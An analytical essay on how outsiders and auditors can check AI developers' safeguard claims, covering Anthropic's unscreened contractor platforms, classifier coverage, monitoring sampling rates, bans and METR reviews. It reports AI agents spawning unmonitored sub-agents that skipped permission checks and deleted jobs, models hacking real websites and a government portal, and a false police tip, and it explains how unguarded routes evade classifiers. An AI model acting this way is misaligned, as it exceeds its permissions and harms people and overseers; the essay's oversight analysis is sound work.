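AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train on those judgments. Many of the people who do this for Anthropic work for outside vendors. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, which described the August Risk Report in detail, reported that the classifiers ran on none of the traffic from these human-feedback platforms from then until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 people with access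 generated about 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day and 2,700 per person.

The cause was a flag, or request setting, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone looking for a harmful exchange later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

One flag therefore undermined all four claims. Without a classifier, nothing blocked a dangerous answer. The monitoring software also had no log to read, so staff had no evidence from it to justify a ban or an investigation.

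Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it manually vetted users who could access its models without classifiers, looking at whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how they handled information security. Its February 2026 report again listed manual vetting of exempt users among its safeguards. The contractors were exempt in practice, but the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says that many vendors had no screening that could stop even CB-1 threat actors, its term for individuals and small groups with limited resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon.

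The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap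 raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is probably right, since few people want to build a biological weapon and most of the 50,000 were presumably doing a paid job. But the review is weakest for red-teamers, where the risk was highest. Anthropic thinks a malicious applicant could have obtained that role. If staff read 30 of the red-teamers' 378 transcripts and found nothing concerning, the 95% upper bound is about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. A red-teamer who asks how to grow a pathogen is doing what the vendor pays him for, so even a reader of the transcript may not be able to tell whether he also wanted the answer. The review also depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which is hard to measure for the same reasons as any classifier's.

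Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was open. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It has now raised its rating for February to low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic also says that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist undetected.

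### Whether an outside test could have found it

An evaluator with a public account could not have found the gap, because every request she sent would have gone through a working classifier. The case resembles the imaginary one of developer B and its private route, except that Anthropic didn't know its route was unguarded.

She could have found it by taking a job with a vendor. On the platform, she could have asked a question that the public product blocks and received an answer. But she might well have thought this was intended, because a company has good reasons to let red-teamers work without classifiers. To see that something was wrong, she would have had to know that Anthropic claimed to vet such users itself, and notice that it hadn't vetted her. She could then have refuted the claim with her own case. She still wouldn't have known that the flag had also turned off logging, or that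 it affected 50,000 people.

In April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic exposed a second failure on the same platforms. Anthropic found that a few people who worked for its data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, and were running models that their work didn't involve. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, that included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic says nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the key for biological weapons, and would worry more about them using it to copy the model's abilities into another model.

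A tip exposed only one of the two cases, perhaps because the other was harder to notice. Someone who learns that colleagues are using a stolen key knows they are breaking a rule, but a contractor who gets an answer from a model with no classifier sees nothing unusual.

Someone inside Anthropic could have found the larger gap without suspecting the contractors. If the servers handled 133 million more exchanges than the classifiers scored, comparing the two totals would have revealed it. Anthropic could also have sent a test request down every route each day and checked that something blocked it. But this works only for routes Anthropic has listed, and in February its list of risks didn't include the contractor platforms.

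The disclosure is good evidence that the gap existed, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure. It also shows that a sincere claim about coverage can be false. There is no sign that Anthropic was lying when it described its safeguards in February, but readers who rightly trusted its honesty would still have been misled. Outsiders assessing operational claims therefore have to consider whether the developer knows how well its safeguards are working, as well as whether it is honest.

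According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosure about its own safeguards, although Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to encourage others to look for them. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have looked and not published what they found. Outsiders can't tell which from the public record, so it would be a mistake to rank Anthropic's coverage below a competitor's because only Anthropic has admitted a problem.

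### The cost of a small gap

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and runs on 99% of traffic. If harmful requests are spread over the routes in the same proportions as other requests, the share it catches is

0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%

The gap seems to lower the average by less than one percentage point. A manager who saw only this average would reasonably pay for a better classifier before looking for the missing 1%.

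Attackers can send a larger share of their requests through the unguarded route than other users do. If a share q of harmful requests takes that route, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests it screens will catch 0.95 × (1 − q) of the total. That is about 86% when q is 10% and 48% when q is 50%. An attacker who uses only the unguarded route avoids the classifier entirely. Coverage stays at 99% in all these cases because harmful requests are too rare to affect the share of all traffic that is screened.

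A better classifier also makes the gap in coverage matter more. The table assumes 10,000 harmful requests, spread evenly over the routes, with 1% of traffic unguarded.

| Recall | Screened but missed | Never screened | Share of failures due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

If a developer's classifier already has a recall of 99.9%, the developer has to find routes the classifier doesn't cover to reduce failures further. Similarly, Thezvi writes that if somebody told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route that avoided the classifiers and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

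An attacker can fail repeatedly on an unguarded route without consequence, whereas each blocked request on a guarded route may leave a record that gets him banned. But he has to know that the unguarded route exists and get onto it. Nobody outside could have deliberately chosen Anthropic's contractor route without first learning of the gap, which must have reduced the real danger considerably. Someone already working there could have discovered the gap with one question.

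A single coverage figure, such as "99% of traffic", doesn't show which requests the classifier misses. It could miss a random 1% of requests on every route to the model, or it could cover all customers and no contractors. The second is much worse, because people can learn which route avoids the classifier. A developer could make the claim more informative by listing each route, its coverage and the kinds of people who can use it. An outsider could then at least test the routes open to her, and a former contractor could say if the list left one out.

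### Reading a sample of the traffic

A developer that says it monitors its traffic is claiming that software or staff review exchanges afterward and find the bad ones. Proving this would require a record of what the monitor read, what it flagged, what a person did about each flag, and what everyone missed. The developer has the first three, but nobody has a record of what everyone missed.

Anthropic's August report is unusually specific about how the company monitors its staff's use of AI agents. The main worry there is that a model will misbehave without being asked to. According to thezvi's summary, one monitor covers all traffic from the most common agent set-ups when the model uses extended thinking, and 5% of other such traffic that involves tools. A second monitor, which also has access to the prompts, covers 25% of the potentially impactful exchanges from the most common coding set-ups.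 Anthropic samples 0.2% of its other internal API traffic that involves tools, and a further 0.02% of everything, though not consistently.

These rates determine how often something has to happen before the monitor is likely to see it. If the monitor reads a random share s of exchanges and a bad action happens n times, the chance that it reads at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Sampling 25% of activity gives a 58% chance of catching at least one of three occurrences. An even chance of catching one takes 14 occurrences at a 5% sampling rate, about 350 at 0.2%, and about 3,500 at 0.02%. Sampling can therefore detect repeated behavior, but it will usually miss a single act, which may be enough to cause severe harm.

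The monitor also has to detect problems in the material it covers. A second stage filters its flags before people see them. Thezvi notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the real problems in two of the categories Anthropic tested. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

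Outsiders can judge the monitoring more easily by failures that came to light in other ways. In one case from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic might not have noticed an agent that did something less disruptive.

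In another case, Anthropic's models hacked real websites during cybersecurity evaluations. Thezvi points out that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past runs. That review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no others. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September, after a much wider search, the company had identified four evaluations in which models reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner.

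A retrospective search on this scale is encouraging because it shows that a company with complete transcripts can look for a problem it didn't know about at the time. The contractor flag put that ability at risk, and Anthropic could still review the affected traffic only because the raw transcripts existed somewhere outside the normal logs.

Since then, Anthropic has been building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. That is a sensible response to failures caused by settings that nobody checked, but outsiders can't verify whether the controls work.

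Even invited reviewers have usually seen descriptions of the monitoring instead of the traffic itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Some examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore saw a more favourable selection and had no way to know it.

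Outsiders have had some access to records of real use. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. The pilot covered only consumer plans, not business plans or the API, and Anthropic reviewed every result before the researchers received it. The pilot is useful for studying how people use Claude but less useful for checking whether Anthropic catches criminals, since someone who wants to automate an attack would probably use the API.

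### Eleven million bans

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The company publishes these figures on a transparency page, along with similar ones for earlier half-years.

The figures show that Anthropic bans a lot of accounts, but not whether those accounts broke its rules or what share of rule-breaking accounts it catches. For example, two companies could each report banning 11.4 million accounts, all of which had broken their rules. If the first company had 12 million rule-breaking accounts in total, it would have caught 95% of them. If the second had 114 million, it would have caught 10%.

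To calculate the share, a reader needs the number of accounts that broke the rules, including those nobody noticed. A classifier's recall is hard to measure for the same reason. The total number of accounts would help a little, because the reader could compare the ban rate over time, but Anthropic doesn't give it alongside the bans.

A rise in bans is also ambiguous, because abuse may have increased, the company may have become better at finding it, or the rules may have changed. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on supported regions. The total therefore combines people who asked for help with a nerve agent and people who signed up in a country where Claude isn't available.

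The count of banned accounts can rise because enforcement is failing. If a banned user comes back under a new name and Anthropic bans him again, he counts twice. A criminal who registers a thousand accounts by script and loses them all adds a thousand to the count, although he may have a thousand more the next day. A company that was very good at keeping people out would have fewer accounts to ban.

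Appeals provide a little information about wrongful bans. The number of users who appealed was about 3.5% of the number banned, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. If banned users who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has no reason to. But it could easily be higher than the 42,000 or so successful appeals, since plenty of people who lose an account open one with another company instead of appealing. Appeals provide no information about accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

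Threat intelligence reports give more detail about fewer cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state spies, extortion gangs and spyware sellers, among others. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they aren't typical of misuse. Readers can learn how attackers work, but they can't use a selection like this to estimate how many attackers there are or how many Anthropic catches.

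One case gives a lower limit on how long misuse can last. Members of a group that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so an identity check at sign-up would not have helped.

Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and attributes this partly to their safeguards. The safeguards may well have driven attackers to weaker models, which would be a success. But Anthropic would have reported the same thing if some attackers had got past the classifiers in a way that also evaded the monitoring.

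### Records that somebody else holds

Some operational figures are easier to check because another organisation has its own record. Anthropic sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic says it submitted 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. NCMEC can check that figure against its own count of the reports it received.

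If Anthropic's count matched NCMEC's, a sceptic would have good evidence that Anthropic had sent as many reports as it said, because Anthropic couldn't change NCMEC's number. If NCMEC's count were lower, Anthropic would have exaggerated or miscounted, or some reports would have been lost.

Anthropic divides its reports into three categories: 12,614 from matching images against a list of known material, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 about other offences such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total. There may be a fourth category that the page doesn't list, or Anthropic may have sorted some reports later than others. The gap probably doesn't matter much, but a comparison with NCMEC's records might explain it.

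Even if the counts agree, they omit any images Anthropic missed. The 12,614 matches depend on the list of known images, and the 2,018 depend on a classifier whose recall on real uploads is unknown. NCMEC can confirm how many reports it received, but it has no record of an image Anthropic never detected. The comparison also covers only services where Anthropic looks for such material, and the page mentions only those Anthropic runs itself.

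Other records overlap only partly with a developer's. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. In July, Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported on the same method of theft and malware delivery. Microsoft could confirm that the hotel attacks took place, though it couldn't see what the attackers had typed into Claude. The victims and the companies that sold the attackers their domain names also have records.

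Vendors know how many people they employed on Anthropic's platforms and roughly how much work they billed for, so they could tell whether 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges are plausible figures. They have no way to know whether a classifier ran on any of those exchanges.

With enough overlapping records, an outsider could estimate how many operations a developer missed, which ban counts don't show. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose security companies and victims independently find 50 hacking operations that used a developer's model, and the developer had already banned the people behind 30 of them. The developer's detection rate would be about 60%. If it had found 200 operations in all, the total would be about 200 / 0.6 ≈ 333, so it would have missed about 133.

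This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change an operation's chance of being on the other. In practice, clumsy attackers are easier for everyone to find, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated detection rate too high. The outsiders would also have to establish which model an attacker had used, though the model usually leaves no trace on the victim's computers. And the developer would have to show which operations it knew about before the outsiders told it. Even so, a reader would learn more from an estimate of 60% that was probably too high than from a count of 11.4 million bans.

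### When the clock starts

To check a claim about incident response, an outsider mostly needs to know when the event happened, when the company noticed it, when it stopped the problem, and when it told the people affected and the public. Only the date of public disclosure is always available to outsiders.

Anthropic says it contained the misuse of the stolen API key within 90 minutes of learning about it, and closed the flaw the same day. This is impressive, and partly checkable, because whoever sent the tip knows when they sent it and the contractors know when the key stopped working. But Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks by then. The response time a company reports therefore depends on whether it counts from the start of the exposure or from when it learned of the misuse. Anthropic told the public in August, about four months after the incident.

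The contractor gap took longer at both stages. It lasted eleven months, closing in April, and the August report corrected February's rating four months after that. Anyone who read the February report between April and August was relying on a rating that had already proved too favourable.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved government bodies that had their own records. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

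The other incident was a false tip to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended behaviour. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) identified one of the organisations as the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the department's website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

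| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Government body told | September 2026 | About two months after the event |
| Harm described | Minor direct effects | Tip marked as spam |

The delays were similar in length, and in both cases the government body could confirm the first and last dates without trusting the developer. The Philadelphia police have the tip and its arrival time, and they know when Anthropic contacted them. The total delay is therefore one of the few operational facts that an outsider can properly establish.

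Outsiders who know only when an incident happened and when the company reported it can't tell what caused the delay. A company that reports after two months may have taken most of that time to notice the incident, in which case it needs better monitoring, or it may have noticed the next day and had its report held up by managers or perhaps lawyers. The date of detection would show which happened, but it is usually recorded only in the company's internal messages. Even if the company discloses a date, it can make itself look prompt by giving the end of its investigation instead of the first alert.

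The police record also did little to expose the incident. The police had the tip all along, but it was in spam and presumably looked like any other false tip. Another party with records can check a developer's account once it knows where to look, but it may not realise it has anything to check. Readers also can't ask those affected if the developer withholds their names, even when it has good security reasons for doing so.

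Published detection delays are also likely to be too short on average, because they include only incidents that somebody found. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year, notices ten of them after an average of five days, and never notices the rest. It can truthfully report an average detection time of five days. If it later found one of the others after eleven months, the average would rise to about 35 days, and its detection would appear to have got worse even though it had found one more incident.

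Developers may also withhold incidents they do know about. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the company's August assessment of misalignment risk. The model wrote that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about how its models behave, and that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, so the public knows that the incident happened, but not when it happened, how long it lasted or how Anthropic found it.

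## What auditors learn from inside the company

Outsiders can't see most of the records behind a developer's operational claims, but the developer can invite an auditor in to read them. Financial auditors can't watch every payment a company makes, so they check a year's operations from records and conversations with staff. Information-security auditors use much the same methods to check, for example, that a company cuts off former employees' access to its computers.

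### Testing a control

To auditors, a control is any procedure that prevents or catches a problem, such as a classifier that screens requests or a rule that a second person must approve changes to the classifier's settings. Auditors assess a control's design by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it, and its operation by asking whether it worked throughout the period under audit.

Suppose a developer says its staff review every flagged account within 24 hours and ban any that were used to ask for help with weapons. An auditor might test the design of this process by following a single account from the first alert to the ban. She might discover that a ban closes the account but leaves its API keys working. To test how the process operated in practice, she would pick flagged accounts at random from the whole year, compare the time of each alert with the time of the review, and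 look for requests sent from accounts after they were banned. She could also judge some cases herself before looking at the staff's decisions.

Readers of an audit certificate need to know which of these tests the auditor did. American accountants issue two types of report on the controls of companies that provide services such as cloud computing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 report on a developer's classifiers would not show whether the developer kept them on after that date.

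Auditors can learn where to look by interviewing employees. An engineer, for example, may mention a route to the model that is missing from the official diagram. But employees can be wrong about their own company, and under American auditing standards an auditor can't conclude from interviews alone that a control works.

Staff surveys have the same weakness. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of what the model could do. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

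Auditors test software differently from people. A team that reviews accounts may do well in March and badly in August, so the auditor needs cases from the whole year. Software generally does the same thing every time until somebody changes it, so an auditor can test an automated control once and then focus on who can change it. For a classifier, she would check the configuration on each route, list every setting that can switch the classifier off, and find out who has used those settings and who approved each use. These checks might well have exposed the flag that left Anthropic's contractor platforms unscreened.

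### Three thousand clean records

The auditor may also want to check directly that the classifier scored the requests it should have. Suppose she picks 3,000 requests at random from the developer's log for the year and finds a classifier score for every one. The formula that gave an upper bound of 4.9% for 60 failed exploits now gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

She can be 95% confident that the classifier missed less than about 0.1% of the logged requests. If one of the 3,000 had lacked a score, that bound would have been about 0.16%, and if three had, about 0.26%.

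A random sample of 3,000 requests gives almost the same bound whether the log contains a million requests or ten billion, so a small team can audit a very large company. But with a bound of 0.1%, a developer that handles 10 million requests a day could still leave almost 10,000 of them unscreened every day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean records. That is feasible if software can look up the scores, but not if a person has to read each exchange.

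The auditor should choose the records herself and draw them from the whole period. Suppose the classifier was down for three days in the year. If she takes her 3,000 records from ten days picked at random, there is about a 92% chance that none of those days falls within the outage. If she spreads the 3,000 over the year and traffic is steady, about 25 of them will come from the outage, and she is almost certain to notice it.

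A more serious limitation is the sampling frame, the list of records the auditor samples from. Her 0.1% figure applies only to requests on that list. If a route to the model isn't logged, she can't sample its requests, and she would get 3,000 clean records even if that route carried half of all traffic. Anthropic's contractor platforms were such a route, so an auditor who read every entry in the normal logs still wouldn't have found the gap.

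When Anthropic first searched for cybersecurity tests in which its models had hacked real websites, it found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. But the list of transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which nobody could have found by reading the original transcripts more carefully.

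Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts in August because they were gathering records to share with METR, which hadn't found anything at that point. The company then started again with roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. This is much better evidence than the first scan, though it still depends on the software detecting signs of access and on Claude recognising incidents.

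### Checking that the list is complete

Financial auditors test a company's books in two directions. They trace ledger entries back to shipping documents to check that the recorded sales happened, and they trace shipping documents to the ledger to check that every sale was recorded.

To check whether a classifier scored every request the model answered, an auditor has to start with a list of those requests produced by some other system and look for a matching score for each. If she starts with the classifier's own log, she will find a score for every request, because the log contains only requests the classifier scored.

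A reconciliation compares two independent counts. Suppose the developer's servers answered 100 million requests in a week and the classifier recorded 99.6 million scores. The developer explains that 250,000 of the missing 400,000 came from customers with an exemption, and that the servers counted another 120,000 twice after a connection failed. The auditor can check these explanations against the list of exemptions and the error logs. The remaining 30,000 requests are unexplained, and she should find out where they came from.

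The auditor can check whether every request has a score by matching requests individually, using the identification number the system gives each one. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the classifier had recorded 400,000 requests twice, the totals would agree even though 400,000 other requests had no score.

The two counts also have to be independent. If a single setting can remove a request from both, they will still match, and the auditor won't notice that the request is missing. She could look for a count that the logging software can't affect, such as customers' bills or the records of cloud companies that resell the model. These have gaps too, and bills would probably have missed Anthropic's contractors because contractors aren't customers.

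Computing time is harder to leave out, since the model can't answer without using it, but it gives only a rough count of exchanges. Suppose a developer serves 100 million exchanges a day and has an unscreened route that carries another 400,000, about as many as Anthropic's contractors generated. The route would add roughly 0.4% to the computing time. If the auditor can predict computing time only to within 2%, she won't notice the addition.

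Auditors can also use reconciliation to check whether bans take effect, by comparing the list of banned accounts with the record of who sent requests afterwards. This comparison can't reveal banned people who came back under other names, because there is no list of them to check against the record.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can do these tests only if the company lets her see the right records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit can give its readers. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR or Apollo Research, another evaluator, so they have experience of such work and stand to benefit from more of it.

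AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

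At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want developers, researchers and governments to fund research and run early pilots.

Each level might involve a different check of the claim that classifiers run on all traffic. An AAL-1 auditor would probably test the classifier and read the developer's description of where it runs. An AAL-2 auditor could also examine the logs, interview engineers and reconcile the counts, but would still depend on the company for a list of its systems. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect a server that the company had deliberately left off that list.

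AAL-2 would therefore be unlikely to expose the imaginary developer B's private route if B set out to hide it. It could be very useful to a company like Anthropic, which seems not to have known about its own gap. An honest company with a broken control has no reason to falsify the second count, so comparing the counts has a good chance of finding the problem. If honest mistakes are more common than fraud, auditors could catch many coverage failures well before anyone works out how to do an AAL-4 audit.

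How long an audit should run depends on how quickly its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring of fast-changing systems, occasional deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Reconciling requests with classifier scores suits continuous monitoring well, because software could do it every night.

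Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to protect secrets. A company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditors would then need some assurance about that AI, especially if the company had built it.

In 2025 developers' written commitments fell well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded what companies had promised in their safety frameworks, and gave one company 0% for third-party verification of its deployment safeguards. A company could do better or worse in practice than it had promised. Several companies have since made further promises about outside evaluators, and METR's work at Anthropic is the most complete published example of an outside evaluator working with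 a developer.

### What METR saw and what its readers saw

In the autumn of 2026, METR published two assessments of Anthropic within about two weeks, based on very different access. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) in Anthropic's August Risk Report. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

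This was in some ways less access than METR had a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it could also interview staff and read other internal documents. In October 2026 the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense, but the report was their only evidence for the argument's premises.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked on the assessment full time for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

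| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | The internal Risk Report | Internal data, the private Risk Report and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
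| What readers got | The whole review of a company document | The conclusions, with much of the evidence missing |

Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than it used. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Readers could follow all of METR's reasoning, but METR had seen little beyond Anthropic's own argument. In November, Anthropic showed METR far more material and removed far more from what METR wrote. The November assessment's conclusion rested on much better evidence, but readers couldn't see most of it.

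METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

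Inside access mattered here because METR had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that someone with only the public models could explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores for the unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

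METR could also compare the public Risk Report with the private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public statement probably reflected the company's best guess accurately, but readers couldn't tell how close that guess was to 2.

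This affected a conclusion about safety. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even with inside access, METR still relied on the company's figures. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The scores are capability claims, which METR could in principle have checked by rerunning some of the tests. Staff also told METR, through informal polls on the company's messaging system, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence.

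Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason is believable, since measurements of what speeds up AI research would interest a competitor. But a reader can't confirm that each redaction served this purpose without seeing the redacted material.

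METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. This is an improvement on METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight study, when OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

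Readers who know where the gaps are still can't know what they would have concluded from the missing evidence. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another evaluator might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5 from the same material. Readers of the November assessment therefore rely less on Anthropic's word than readers of a Risk Report do, but much more on METR's judgement. This is an improvement if METR is competent and has less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer. Readers could be more confident if a second evaluator had seen the same evidence and agreed.

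Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment and published the review in the August Risk Report. In that review, Claude criticised the company for redacting an informative incident. Claude had access to internal messages and documents that Jurkovic and colleagues did not. But Anthropic trains Claude and chose what to give it, so the review isn't independent in the ISO/IEC sense. It is closer to the work of an internal audit department, which can find embarrassing problems but can't reassure an outsider who distrusts the company. The review also concerned the risk that Claude models themselves are misaligned, which would give a sceptic a second reason to be cautious about a favourable review.

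### Classifiers and bans as subjects for an audit

These METR reviews concern misalignment and the automation of research. In none of them did METR audit whether Anthropic's classifiers run on all customer traffic or whether its bans keep people out. Companies and evaluators have so far focused much of their attention on models that might act against their developers, whereas classifier coverage and account enforcement matter mostly for misuse by people.

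OpenAI's first embedded assessments have a similar focus. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the assessments would concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim covers every event over a period, so Apollo will face the same completeness problem as an auditor of classifier coverage.

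Outsiders have come closest to auditing how a safeguard operates in their work on internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this. In a financial audit, the auditor normally retests a repaired control before relying on it.

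Classifier coverage may be easier to audit than the subject METR took on in November. The auditor would need a list of routes, a count of the requests on each, the classifier's records and the list of exemptions. None of this would help a competitor train a better model. The total amount of traffic is commercially sensitive, but the auditor could publish percentages, such as the share of requests on each route with a matching score. If she found an unguarded route, she would have to wait for the company to close it before telling the public, but after that there would be little reason to redact the result.

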